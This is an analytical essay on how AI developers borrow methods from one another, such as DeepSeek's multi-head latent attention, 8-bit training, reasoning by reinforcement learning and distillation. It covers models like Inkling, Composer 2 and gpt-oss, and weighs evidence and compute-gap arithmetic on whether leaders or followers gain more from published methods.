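Thinking Machines Lab had ample money and experience. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded it, and it raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. On July 15, 2026 it released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, over three times as many as V3.

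Thinking Machines Lab writes in *Inkling* (2026) that the model's expert layers largely follow DeepSeek-V3. Each layer has 256 experts, as in V3, but sends each token to six of them instead of eight and has two shared experts instead of one. Inkling balances the load with DeepSeek's bias method. The company trained the large weight matrices with Muon and the other parameters with Adam. The release also includes extra layers for multi-token prediction, which Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) recommends for faster generation.

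For attention, Thinking Machines went its own way. Raschka read the details from the configuration. Of Inkling's 66 layers, 55 look only at the last 512 tokens. The other 11 look at the whole text, using GQA with eight key-value heads. The company gives no reason for passing over MLA, but some arithmetic suggests one. Only the 11 global layers have a cache that keeps growing. If each head has 128 numbers, as in V3, the growing cache takes

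2 × 11 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 45,056 bytes per token

V3 needs 70,272 bytes of cache per token, even with MLA. For a full 128K context of 131,072 tokens, Inkling would use about 6 GB, including the short windows, and V3 would use 9.2 GB. MLA in the global layers could have cut Inkling's total to about 2 GB, a much smaller saving than in a model where every layer reads the whole text.

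MLA would also have been awkward to combine with Inkling's other features. Inkling normalises its queries and keys and mixes each key and value with those of the preceding few tokens. Both steps work on complete keys, which MLA avoids rebuilding during generation.

Inkling had mixed results against Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It scored higher on a test of following instructions (79.8 to 73.3) and one of factual knowledge (43.9 to 38.1), but much lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test (54.3 to 62.1), and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (63.8 to 82.7). Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as a base for customers to adapt. The scores can't show whether Inkling's attention method was a good choice, because the two models also differ in their training data and much else.

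### Chinese models as teachers and foundations

Besides adopting designs from Chinese labs, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, before starting reinforcement learning. This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The company says that this stage used a small fraction of the compute and that most went to reinforcement learning, which involved more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The stage may still matter more than its share of compute suggests, since DeepSeek needed only a few thousand examples to make R1's reasoning readable.

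Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's K2.5. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how the company took K2.5's weights, continued pretraining with a focus on code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in an imitation of the real Cursor environment. Cursor confirmed the origin of the base model only after users had spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute for its own training as Moonshot had used for K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi and ranked third on an index of coding agents.

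K2.5 uses MLA, and further training doesn't normally change a network's architecture. So American programmers have probably been using MLA in an American product, although no American company appears among the gallery's MLA cards. A company in Cursor's position could adopt MLA without making any decision about attention, because MLA came with the weights.

### Methods that developers turned down

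MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had used linear attention in earlier models but returned to full attention for M2. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, so long texts take much less computation. MiniMax (2025) explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it clearly beats full attention in a real product. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company had tried mixing full attention with linear attention and with short windows, but at larger scales these versions did poorly at connecting clues from different parts of a long document.

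Zhipu's experiments point the same way. It converted half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model to kinds of attention that need less compute and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. When every other layer was limited to short windows, the score on a long-text test at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 44.9. When Zhipu instead searched for the layers that least needed full attention and converted those, the score fell only to 69.6. DeepSeek's sparse attention can also lose accuracy, because its indexer can miss a token that matters, so Zhipu overstates the case in calling it "lossless by construction". Zhipu's own test of it on GLM-4.7-Flash showed a small loss at the longest length. That model is different from the one in the other experiments, so the results don't compare the methods directly.

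Inkling and Trinity both use short windows in most of their layers, which seems to conflict with these findings. But those models had the windows from the start of pretraining, while Zhipu converted a finished model, and a method that works in one company's training process can fail in another's.

MiniMax initially refused to use sparse attention, but its M3 model uses the company's own version, built on top of GQA. Alibaba has also built its own learned indexer for one of its Qwen models. Both companies use the general idea of selecting which tokens to read, but not DeepSeek's design.

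The Qwen team left DeepSeek's shared expert, which processes every token, out of the main Qwen3 models, then included one in Qwen3-Next. Moonshot's architecture is among the closest to V3, but according to Raschka, its Kimi K2.5 model leaves out V3's multi-token prediction.

### Is this imitation?

American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation. Hsiao (2026) observes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing now goes both ways. After Inkling's release, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 turned the accusation around in *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* (2026; roughly, "Using DeepSeek's architecture, American models start copying Chinese homework"). The article is milder than its title. In it, the outlet accepts that borrowing from open models is legitimate and finds it more embarrassing that Inkling scored below the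 Chinese models it had learned from.

Selective uptake is good evidence that adopters understand the methods they copy. V3's number of heads was chosen for the H800, and a company copying blindly would have kept that number whatever chips it used. Zhipu noticed this problem, and it also found and largely fixed a conflict between MLA and Muon that neither method's original report had described. Arcee developed its new balancing rule after diagnosing a failing run itself. The evidence is weaker for Inkling, because Thinking Machines published no experiments that isolate its main departures from common practice, and weaker still for Mistral Large 3, whose announcement doesn't cover the borrowed design.

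The adopters were selective, but they still relied on other labs' work. Arcee and Thinking Machines would have had to develop and test their own expert layers if DeepSeek hadn't published its design, and Cursor would have needed another base model. The adopters also published Muon Split and Arcee's balancing rule, so DeepSeek and Moonshot can use these corrections to their own methods.

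## Do the closed leaders use what followers publish?

Outsiders can't look up how Claude, GPT or Gemini handles attention, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release neither the weights nor the configuration files of these models. The available evidence is indirect: executives' comments about DeepSeek (mostly from early 2025), the open models that some closed developers have released, and what the companies did after DeepSeek's success.

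### What executives said about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after V3. US and European technology stocks then lost nearly $1 trillion in a day (Fortune, 2025), and the heads of American AI companies had to say publicly how much DeepSeek had really achieved.

Amodei gave the most detailed answer. He credited V3 with "genuine and impressive innovations", particularly in managing the KV cache and pushing mixture of experts further than before. He thought people should have taken notice when V3 came out and added "we certainly did", so Anthropic was evidently following DeepSeek's work within weeks. But he predicted that American companies would match V3's low cost and "won't do this by copying DeepSeek". Later in the essay he wrote that both American and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations, to the extent that US labs "haven't already discovered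 them".

These statements are compatible, because the remark about copying concerns total cost and the later one concerns particular methods. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei assumed, a model from the end of 2024 should cost a third to a quarter as much to train as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two in compute, so it should cost about an eighth as much. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.576 million is about $45 million, and Amodei put Sonnet's cost at a few tens of millions. V3 therefore cost roughly what a comparable model from any competent lab would have cost on that trend. American companies could expect to reach a similar cost without DeepSeek's papers, but they could still use any method in the papers that they lacked.

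The argument has two weaknesses. Amodei also wrote that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. At a fourfold gain per year, that gap is worth a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, less than he allows for. More importantly, the trend combines gains from many methods, some of which companies learn from each other's papers. If reading DeepSeek's reports supplies part of Anthropic's yearly gain, then Anthropic stays on the trend partly by copying DeepSeek.

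Amodei didn't reveal whether Anthropic already had something like multi-head latent attention (MLA), but his praise is a hint that it didn't. He wanted to show that DeepSeek's success was no argument against export controls, and he was willing to play down R1, which he said "essentially replicates" OpenAI's o1. If Anthropic had already compressed its cache in a similar way, he could have played down V3's cache too. But he may have kept quiet to protect a secret.

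OpenAI's staff talked mainly about reasoning. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. On Microsoft's January 29 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella similarly said that DeepSeek had "some real innovations", including "some of the things that even OpenAI found in o1", and that all of this now "gets commoditized". Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner, so Nadella was in a position to know, but his remark doesn't independently confirm Chen's.

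Nadella came closer to an admission when he said Microsoft was working hard on software optimisations. He mentioned both those "that come because of what DeepSeek has done" and its years of work with OpenAI on making GPT models cheaper. His wording is garbled, but he seems to have meant that Microsoft was doing both. If so, the company that ran much of OpenAI's computing was already using something it had learned from DeepSeek. But he may have meant only faster ways to run open models.

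Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less specific, calling R1 "impressive" and promising "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). A few days later he said DeepSeek had done "a couple of really nice things" but that the reaction was "wildly overstated", as The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek* reports.

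Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave DeepSeek the least credit. He called its model probably the best work to come out of China but saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*. Slashdot's *DeepMind Chief Dismisses DeepSeek's AI Breakthrough as 'Known Techniques'* (2025) quotes him as saying that many of the techniques were ones "we invented at Google and at DeepMind". He was right that Google had published the methods DeepSeek built on, but DeepSeek itself added the compressed cache and the finer-grained experts.

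Mark Zuckerberg was the most direct about intending to borrow. On an earnings call (Meta, 2025), he told an analyst that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" that Meta was "still digesting", and that it had advances "that we will hope to implement in our systems". He added that he expected the rest of the field to learn something from every new company's launch. But Meta trailed the leaders and published its own models, so his statement doesn't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google also borrow.

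Some executives of the leading companies and their partners conceded that V3's engineering was at least partly new, and some claimed that OpenAI had been first with reasoning. None of them named a DeepSeek method that the leaders had used in their own models.

### What outsiders said

Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm with good contacts in the chip industry, made bolder claims. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had achieved things that leading labs had not, and predicted that Western labs would copy any published improvement "almost immediately". They also wrote that MLA had "caught the eyes of many leading US labs", but didn't reveal who told them this. They wrongly credited MLA alone with the 93.3% cut in V2's cache.

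William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, went further, telling Goldman in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that he would be "shocked" if OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hadn't implemented DeepSeek's techniques within days. This was a guess, and it can't be right for a method like MLA, which labs normally can't adopt until their next big pretraining run. In the same article, the analyst Daniel Newman expected OpenAI and others to move more slowly, first checking whether DeepSeek's results held up.

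### Open models from closed developers

A few companies that keep their main models closed have also released open ones. Raschka describes several of these in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, and OpenAI details its own in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The table also includes Llama 4, Meta's successor to Llama 3, because Zuckerberg had said that Meta hoped to use DeepSeek's advances.

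| Model | Parameters | Attention | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | MLA | 9 small ones active per token |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | GQA; every second layer reads only 128 tokens | 4 of 128 active per token |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | GQA; five layers in six read only a short window | none |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | 270 billion | GQA | 8 large ones, plus a block that is always active |
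| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 400 billion | GQA | 2 large ones active per token, in every second layer |

All four American models use grouped-query attention (GQA) rather than MLA. But they are all much smaller than V3, and MLA is mostly found in very large models.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, 15 months after DeepSeek had published MLA. The company traces the alternation of full and 128-token layers to its own GPT-3, from 2020. That pattern already saves a lot of memory. Only 18 of the larger model's 36 layers have a cache that keeps growing with the text. With 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers each, stored in 16 bits, the growing part takes

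2 × 18 layers × 8 heads × 64 numbers × 2 bytes = 36,864 bytes per token

V3 needs 70,272 bytes of cache per token. If OpenAI had used V3's version of MLA in the 18 full-attention layers, the cache would have shrunk further, to 20,736 bytes per token. That would have saved about 2 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens, which is useful, but OpenAI might reasonably have decided it didn't justify a more complicated form of attention.

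OpenAI also stored the experts' weights in the industry's 4-bit format, MXFP4. Each weight takes 4.25 bits on average, including its part of the shared scale, so the larger model takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on one 80 GB chip. OpenAI introduced the 4-bit numbers in post-training so that the model could adapt to them. DeepSeek later did the same for the experts in V4. In this case the leader published first, and the follower could learn from its open model.

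Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, resembles MLA, but the similarity is too general to count as evidence of borrowing. In the layers that read the whole text, Gemma 4 uses the same vectors as keys and values, which reduces the cache. It also applies position information to only a quarter of the pairs of numbers that normally carry it. MLA likewise stores one vector for both keys and values, and keeps position in a small separate key. But storing one vector instead of two is an obvious way to save memory, and Gemma 4 lacks the learned compression that defines MLA.

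Grok 2.5 is the most informative of these models in one respect, because it was xAI's main commercial model in 2024 before the company released the weights. Its eight large experts follow what Raschka calls an older trend. Its always-active block serves the same function as DeepSeek's shared expert, but is twice as wide as in the classic design. xAI could have taken the idea from DeepSeek or from the older work that DeepSeek credits. Grok 2.5 is also too old to show what xAI did after V3.

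Llama 4 came out in April 2025, just over two months after Zuckerberg's remarks. Raschka finds its overall design very similar to V3's. Both use a mixture of experts, unlike the dense Llama 3, but V3 has more and smaller experts and uses them in nearly every layer. Two months is also too short to plan, train and test a large model with a new design, so Meta must have settled most of Llama 4's architecture before R1 caused alarm. DeepSeek's earlier papers may have influenced it, and so may Google's.

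### Why an open model may differ from the company's main ones

Raschka thinks OpenAI probably built gpt-oss specifically for release rather than copying one of its commercial models. OpenAI wanted the smaller version to run on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which is irrelevant to a model that runs in a data centre. A company also has reason to leave its best private methods out of anything it publishes.

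But secrecy is a poor explanation for the absence of MLA in particular. DeepSeek had already published the method, so including it would have taught rivals little. If OpenAI's main models did use MLA in mid-2025, the company had working software for it and little to hide except that it was using DeepSeek's method. The choice of GQA is therefore slight evidence that MLA wasn't OpenAI's standard method at the time. The evidence is only slight because MLA helps most in models several times larger and GQA works with nearly all existing software.

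OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have some things in common with its closed models. OpenAI gave them a tokenizer from the same family as GPT-4o's, reused GPT-4o's filter for dangerous biological and chemical material, and used techniques similar to those behind o3 to train them to reason. But it didn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the algorithm resembles DeepSeek's.

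### What the companies did

According to Goldman, Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to respond to DeepSeek. That fits Zuckerberg's statement that the company was still digesting the work, and Meta very likely learned something from it. There are no similar reports about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but studying a rival's paper is routine and wouldn't normally make the news.

OpenAI's visible reaction to DeepSeek was commercial. It made its o3-mini reasoning model free for all users, which Futurism describes as an apparent attempt to compete with DeepSeek. Altman wrote in a public question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this wasn't the highest priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss about six months later. DeepSeek may well have influenced that release, but OpenAI could have done all this without changing how it trains its models.

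The display of reasoning is a similar case. Amodei suspects that R1 drew so much attention largely because it showed users its chain of thought, while o1 showed only the final answer. Gpt-oss also shows its full chain of thought, but users of an open-weight model run it themselves, so the developer has no practical way to hide the text it generates. Showing the chain of thought therefore isn't a sign of borrowing.

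Leaders also use followers' weights in safety research. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether the release would make dangerous biological knowledge more available. It fine-tuned a private copy of the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might, then ran biology tests on that copy and on open models from other developers. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well as the altered copy without such fine-tuning. OpenAI took this as evidence that releasing gpt-oss would probably do little to advance the most dangerous capabilities of open models.

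This is a documented case of a leader using what followers release, and it affected an important decision. But OpenAI used the models as a benchmark for risk, which didn't require it to adopt anything from how the other developers built them.

### The argument from falling prices

In September 2026, the anonymous blog post *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had sharply cut what they charge for cached input, and called this "proof" that both had adopted DeepSeek's cache methods. Cached input is text that the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long coding session. If the company has kept the KV cache, it can charge less because it doesn't have to process the text again.

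The table gives prices per million tokens. The cached price for GPT-6 Sol, which the blogger leaves out, comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Cached as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 5% |

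Cached input became 60% cheaper at Anthropic and 80% cheaper at OpenAI, as the blogger stresses, but new input became cheaper too. Both companies halved the price of cached input relative to new input, and only this halving needs an explanation involving the cache. A factor of two is small compared with the tenfold reduction in cache size from DeepSeek's V3.2 to V4-Pro. A company could halve the relative price by storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16, by limiting more layers to short windows, or by accepting a lower profit.

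GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol also came out within a week of each other. The price of cached input halved between them, while the price of new input stayed the same. OpenAI may have changed the model's attention, but it may just as well have changed only the price.

The timing also weakens the blogger's claim. The most striking figure, 890 bytes of cache per token, comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in the same month as the models that supposedly copied it. V4 had come out only after early April. Within five months, Zhipu added DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention to a model that already used MLA, so OpenAI or Anthropic could conceivably have done something similar with V4's methods, but they would have had to work quickly.

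OpenAI credits the lower prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to improvements in inference and caching, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). This supports the part of the blogger's case that says better caching played a role, but it doesn't show whose caching methods OpenAI used. The headline of *GPT-6 Sol 降价 50% 的秘密* (roughly, "The secret of GPT-6 Sol's 50% price cut"), from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, instead attributes the cut to a reshuffle of OpenAI's product tiers, in which one called Terra disappeared.

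### Four tests for borrowing

Two teams often develop the same method independently, as happened with GQA. Timing, details, acknowledgement and need can help show whether a leader borrowed a method.

If a leader used a method before a follower published it, the leader didn't borrow it from that publication. If the leader's version appeared later, borrowing is possible only if the leader's engineers had enough time to test the method and train a model with it.

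Matching details can come close to proving that one lab borrowed from another. Many teams might think of compressing the cache, but few would independently settle on a vector of 512 numbers plus a position key of 64. Finding the same mistake, or the same setting that only makes sense on the original team's hardware, is even stronger evidence.

Acknowledgement is the simplest evidence. A citation shows that the developer knew the method, but the absence of one shows little when the company publishes almost nothing about its models.

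A company is more likely to adopt a method if it has the problem the method solves and no equally good solution of its own.

Nvidia's adoption of DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe passes all four tests. For the closed leaders, outsiders can almost never check the details and seldom find an acknowledgement, so they have to rely mostly on timing and need. That evidence can show that borrowing is likely or unlikely, but it can't prove it.

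### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek published MLA in May 2024, and the leaders have trained several generations of models since, so they have had time to borrow it. There is no sign that any of them had it earlier. Amodei treated DeepSeek's cache management as new in January 2025, and Patel and colleagues described American labs as interested in it, which they would have had little reason to be if they were already using it.

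There are no copied details to examine. The open models from OpenAI and Google use grouped-query attention (GQA), and neither company has said that it uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) in a closed model.

The leaders need small caches because they serve huge numbers of users and sell agents that work through long texts, but it isn't clear whether they needed DeepSeek's method, MLA, to get them. OpenAI could build a model with a smaller growing cache than DeepSeek V3's by using short windows and GQA. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out a month before DeepSeek's R1, cost less and could handle much longer texts. They also think that DeepSeek was selling at cost while Google probably wasn't. If they are right, Google could already serve long texts more cheaply than DeepSeek.

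The leaders have very likely at least tested MLA. Patel and colleagues write that the method took DeepSeek's team several months and a lot of chip time to develop, while a reader of the paper could quickly try it on a small model. Of the three methods considered here, MLA is therefore the one they are most likely to have borrowed. At least one leader has plausibly used MLA or something derived from it, but nobody outside the labs can name a model that does, and the open models are slight evidence against it.

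### 8-bit training

The timing suggests that the leaders didn't borrow FP8 training from V3, or at least not the basic method. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that leading US labs had been training with FP8 "for some time". They don't name the labs or say how they know, but the claim is easy to believe because Nvidia's software and Microsoft's published method were both available before V3.

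The evidence on details is limited. OpenAI describes the chips and software it used to train gpt-oss, and says the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, but it doesn't name the number format used in pretraining. The 4-bit format of the released weights comes from the industry standard, not from DeepSeek.

Whether the leaders needed DeepSeek's method is harder to judge, because a company that already trains in 8 bits may still want a better way of doing it. Nvidia replaced its own working FP8 recipe with DeepSeek's. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on H100s, which are similar to the H800s DeepSeek used, so it could have gained from the same finer scales and more precise addition. Google designs its own chips and had less use for a fix DeepSeek devised for the H800. The method's advantage was also temporary, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips support finer scales in hardware.

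The leaders therefore probably came to 8-bit training on their own. Some may have taken refinements from the V3 report, which Nvidia's example makes quite believable, but no public evidence shows that they did.

### Reasoning by reinforcement learning

OpenAI was clearly first with reasoning models, releasing a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was also out before R1, so Google can't have needed R1 to learn that the approach worked. Anthropic's position is less certain, because the only evidence is Amodei's statement that it was among the companies that had found reinforcement learning to work for mathematics and coding.

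If anything, DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI, because o1 had shown that such a model was possible. OpenAI also claimed to have proof that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. That claim and Chen's statement that DeepSeek had found the core ideas independently could both be true, because a company can work out a training method itself and still train on a rival's outputs.

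Later work made the distillation claim less important. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Hugging Face researcher Lewis Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's answers, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the model suggested DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without OpenAI's answers.

The leaders may still have learned something from R1-Zero's success without human-written solutions. Chen's phrase "some of the core ideas" doesn't make clear whether OpenAI already knew this was possible, and Amodei doesn't discuss R1-Zero in his essay, where he calls R1 much less interesting than V3. The DeepSeek paper also described what had failed and how long the training took, which could have saved a rival some experiments.

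The dates show that OpenAI and Google didn't get reasoning models from DeepSeek, and Anthropic probably didn't either. None of the three has published the algorithm behind its main reasoning models, so it is unknown whether they later adopted particular improvements, such as DeepSeek's method of training without a value model or Qwen's revision of that method.

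## Who gains more when a follower publishes a better method?

Outsiders can't tell which published methods Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use in their closed models, but they can work out what would follow if a leader adopted one. How much each side would gain depends on the size of the training run, the hardware and the methods the leader already has.

### A worked example

A lab's effective compute is its training compute times two multipliers, one for the methods every lab has and one for its private methods. Suppose a follower has one unit of training compute and no private methods. A leader has ten units and a private method worth 2x, so its effective compute is 20. The follower then discovers a new method, also worth 2x.

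| What happens | Follower | Leader | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 20 | 20x |
| The follower keeps the method secret | 2 | 20 | 10x |
| It publishes, and the leader adopts the method | 2 | 40 | 20x |
| It publishes, but the method is the one the leader already had | 2 | 20 | 10x |
| It publishes, and the method is worth 3x at the leader's scale | 2 | 60 | 30x |
| It publishes, and the method is worth 1.1x on the leader's hardware | 2 | 22 | 11x |

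The follower's effective compute doubles in every case, so publishing doesn't make its own model worse. But by publishing, it can lose the ground it gained on the leader. If the leader already had the method, the follower keeps that ground, although other followers can now catch up with it.

Some methods are worth more to the follower because they make up for weak hardware, as part of DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe did for the H800. The worst method for a follower to publish is one that helps more at larger scale, because publishing it leaves the follower further behind than before the discovery.

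The leader also needs time to test a method and train a model with it. Suppose the follower publishes a new 2x method every year and the leader takes six months to adopt each one. The lead is then 10x for half of each year and 20x for the other half. A follower that publishes its methods can therefore keep a head start in using them, but only while it keeps discovering new ones.

### Do large developers get more from the same method?

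Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether a method saves the same share of compute at every scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team, mostly at MIT, looked for the sources of that gain.

They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the position encoding, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

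The methods evidently overlap, so a leader with many private methods may get less than 2x from the follower's discovery. If the discount were the same as in this experiment, the leader would gain about 1.6x, and the lead in the example would end at 16x instead of 20x.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each family:

loss above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

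C is the training compute, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. To find the compute multiplier of a new method, set its loss equal to the old method's and solve for the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

multiplier = k × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is a constant, k. If the new method's exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with compute. An exponent 18% larger turns a 2x method into a 3x one at ten times the compute, as in the table.

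The transformer has this kind of advantage over the LSTM. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to an early form of transformer improved efficiency 352x. DeepMind's better balance between model size and training text contributed a further 3.7x, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. At 10¹⁶ operations the total might be only 20x, so companies with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than companies with small budgets have.

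These are bold extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at about a millionth of the compute for which the team gives its estimates. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs well than transformers, which may exaggerate the difference between the two. But when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain.

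The gains that grew with scale came from two big changes, both made at Google or its DeepMind subsidiary, so the result is less discouraging for followers than it looks. When the team replaced four modern components of the transformer with older ones, the exponent hardly changed. Most of the methods that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen have published are also refinements of the transformer, so they probably help large and small developers about equally. There are exceptions, such as Meta's multi-token prediction, which helped only larger models.

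Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose value grows with scale may look modest in small tests. So a follower could publish a method without knowing how good it is, and a leader with more compute could find out first.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model with the compute it already has.

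In the example, suppose that finding serious security flaws in software takes 20 units of effective compute. At first only the leader has that much. Once the follower publishes its method, any company with 10 units of training compute can find these flaws too. But the leader now has 40 units of effective compute and may reach abilities that no other company has. A published method can therefore spread an ability widely without threatening the leader's position.

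Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, examine an argument that some of them had made earlier, that cheap models eventually catch up anyway. They compare a small developer with a fixed budget to a leader whose spending grows every year. Both benefit from the same improvements in algorithms, data and hardware. The difference in loss after t years is

gap = A (g^t C₀)^(−α) − A ((i × g)^t C₀)^(−α)

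where g is the yearly growth in efficiency that both share, i is the yearly growth in the leader's spending, and C₀ is the compute they both start with. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap does too.

The gap between the two developers' losses can take a long time to shrink. Suppose that efficiency and the leader's spending both grow fourfold a year, α is 0.1 (Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093), and both developers start with a loss of 1 above the minimum. The gap grows to 0.25 over the first five years. It is still 0.19 after ten years and 0.06 after twenty.

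The argument assumes that the small developer gets every improvement in algorithms, but a much weaker assumption is enough. Fogelson and colleagues prove the result for any two growth rates, as long as the small developer's effective compute keeps growing. Private methods would therefore delay the convergence but not prevent it.

The choice of measure matters more. If a score has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the leader's and follower's results must converge in this way. The leader's advantage can last or grow on measures with no limit, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete.

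One model can make substantially fewer errors than another even when their scores are close. When errors are rare, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α). With DeepMind's estimate of 0.154 for α, a leader with 20 times the follower's effective compute makes 37% fewer errors. If the ratio stays at 20, this remains true even when both models score above 99%. If the follower in the example kept its 2x method secret, the leader would still make 30% fewer errors.

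### Epoch AI's case that compute wins

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. If a method benefits both sides equally, the gap remains tenfold. To narrow it, followers need improvements that help them more than they help the leaders.

Followers could gain ground on the leaders by discovering methods faster, and scarce compute does push them to try riskier ideas. But testing ideas takes compute too, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

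Followers can also copy the leaders, even without a paper. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Its version scored 80%, compared with 90% for the original, and used about half the compute. But the leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. Followers also still have to do research of their own, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

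This argument is weakest on the size of the spillovers. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by similar firms increased a company's market value by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this result isn't directly comparable to training efficiency.

Spillovers can also run both ways but be unequal. If the leader's private method in the example leaked, the follower's effective compute would double and the leader's wouldn't change. Followers lack more of the leaders' methods than leaders lack of theirs, so they have more to learn from an employee who changes jobs. But leaders get the followers' full technical reports, while followers get only hints about the leaders' methods. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

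Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A follower that made a discovery of that size could cancel out a tenfold gap in compute until the leaders copied it.

### Learning from the leaders' outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation the followers' best chance of narrowing the gap. If distillation tripled the follower's effective compute in the example, the lead would fall from 20x to about 7x. A leader can gain much less from a weaker model's outputs.

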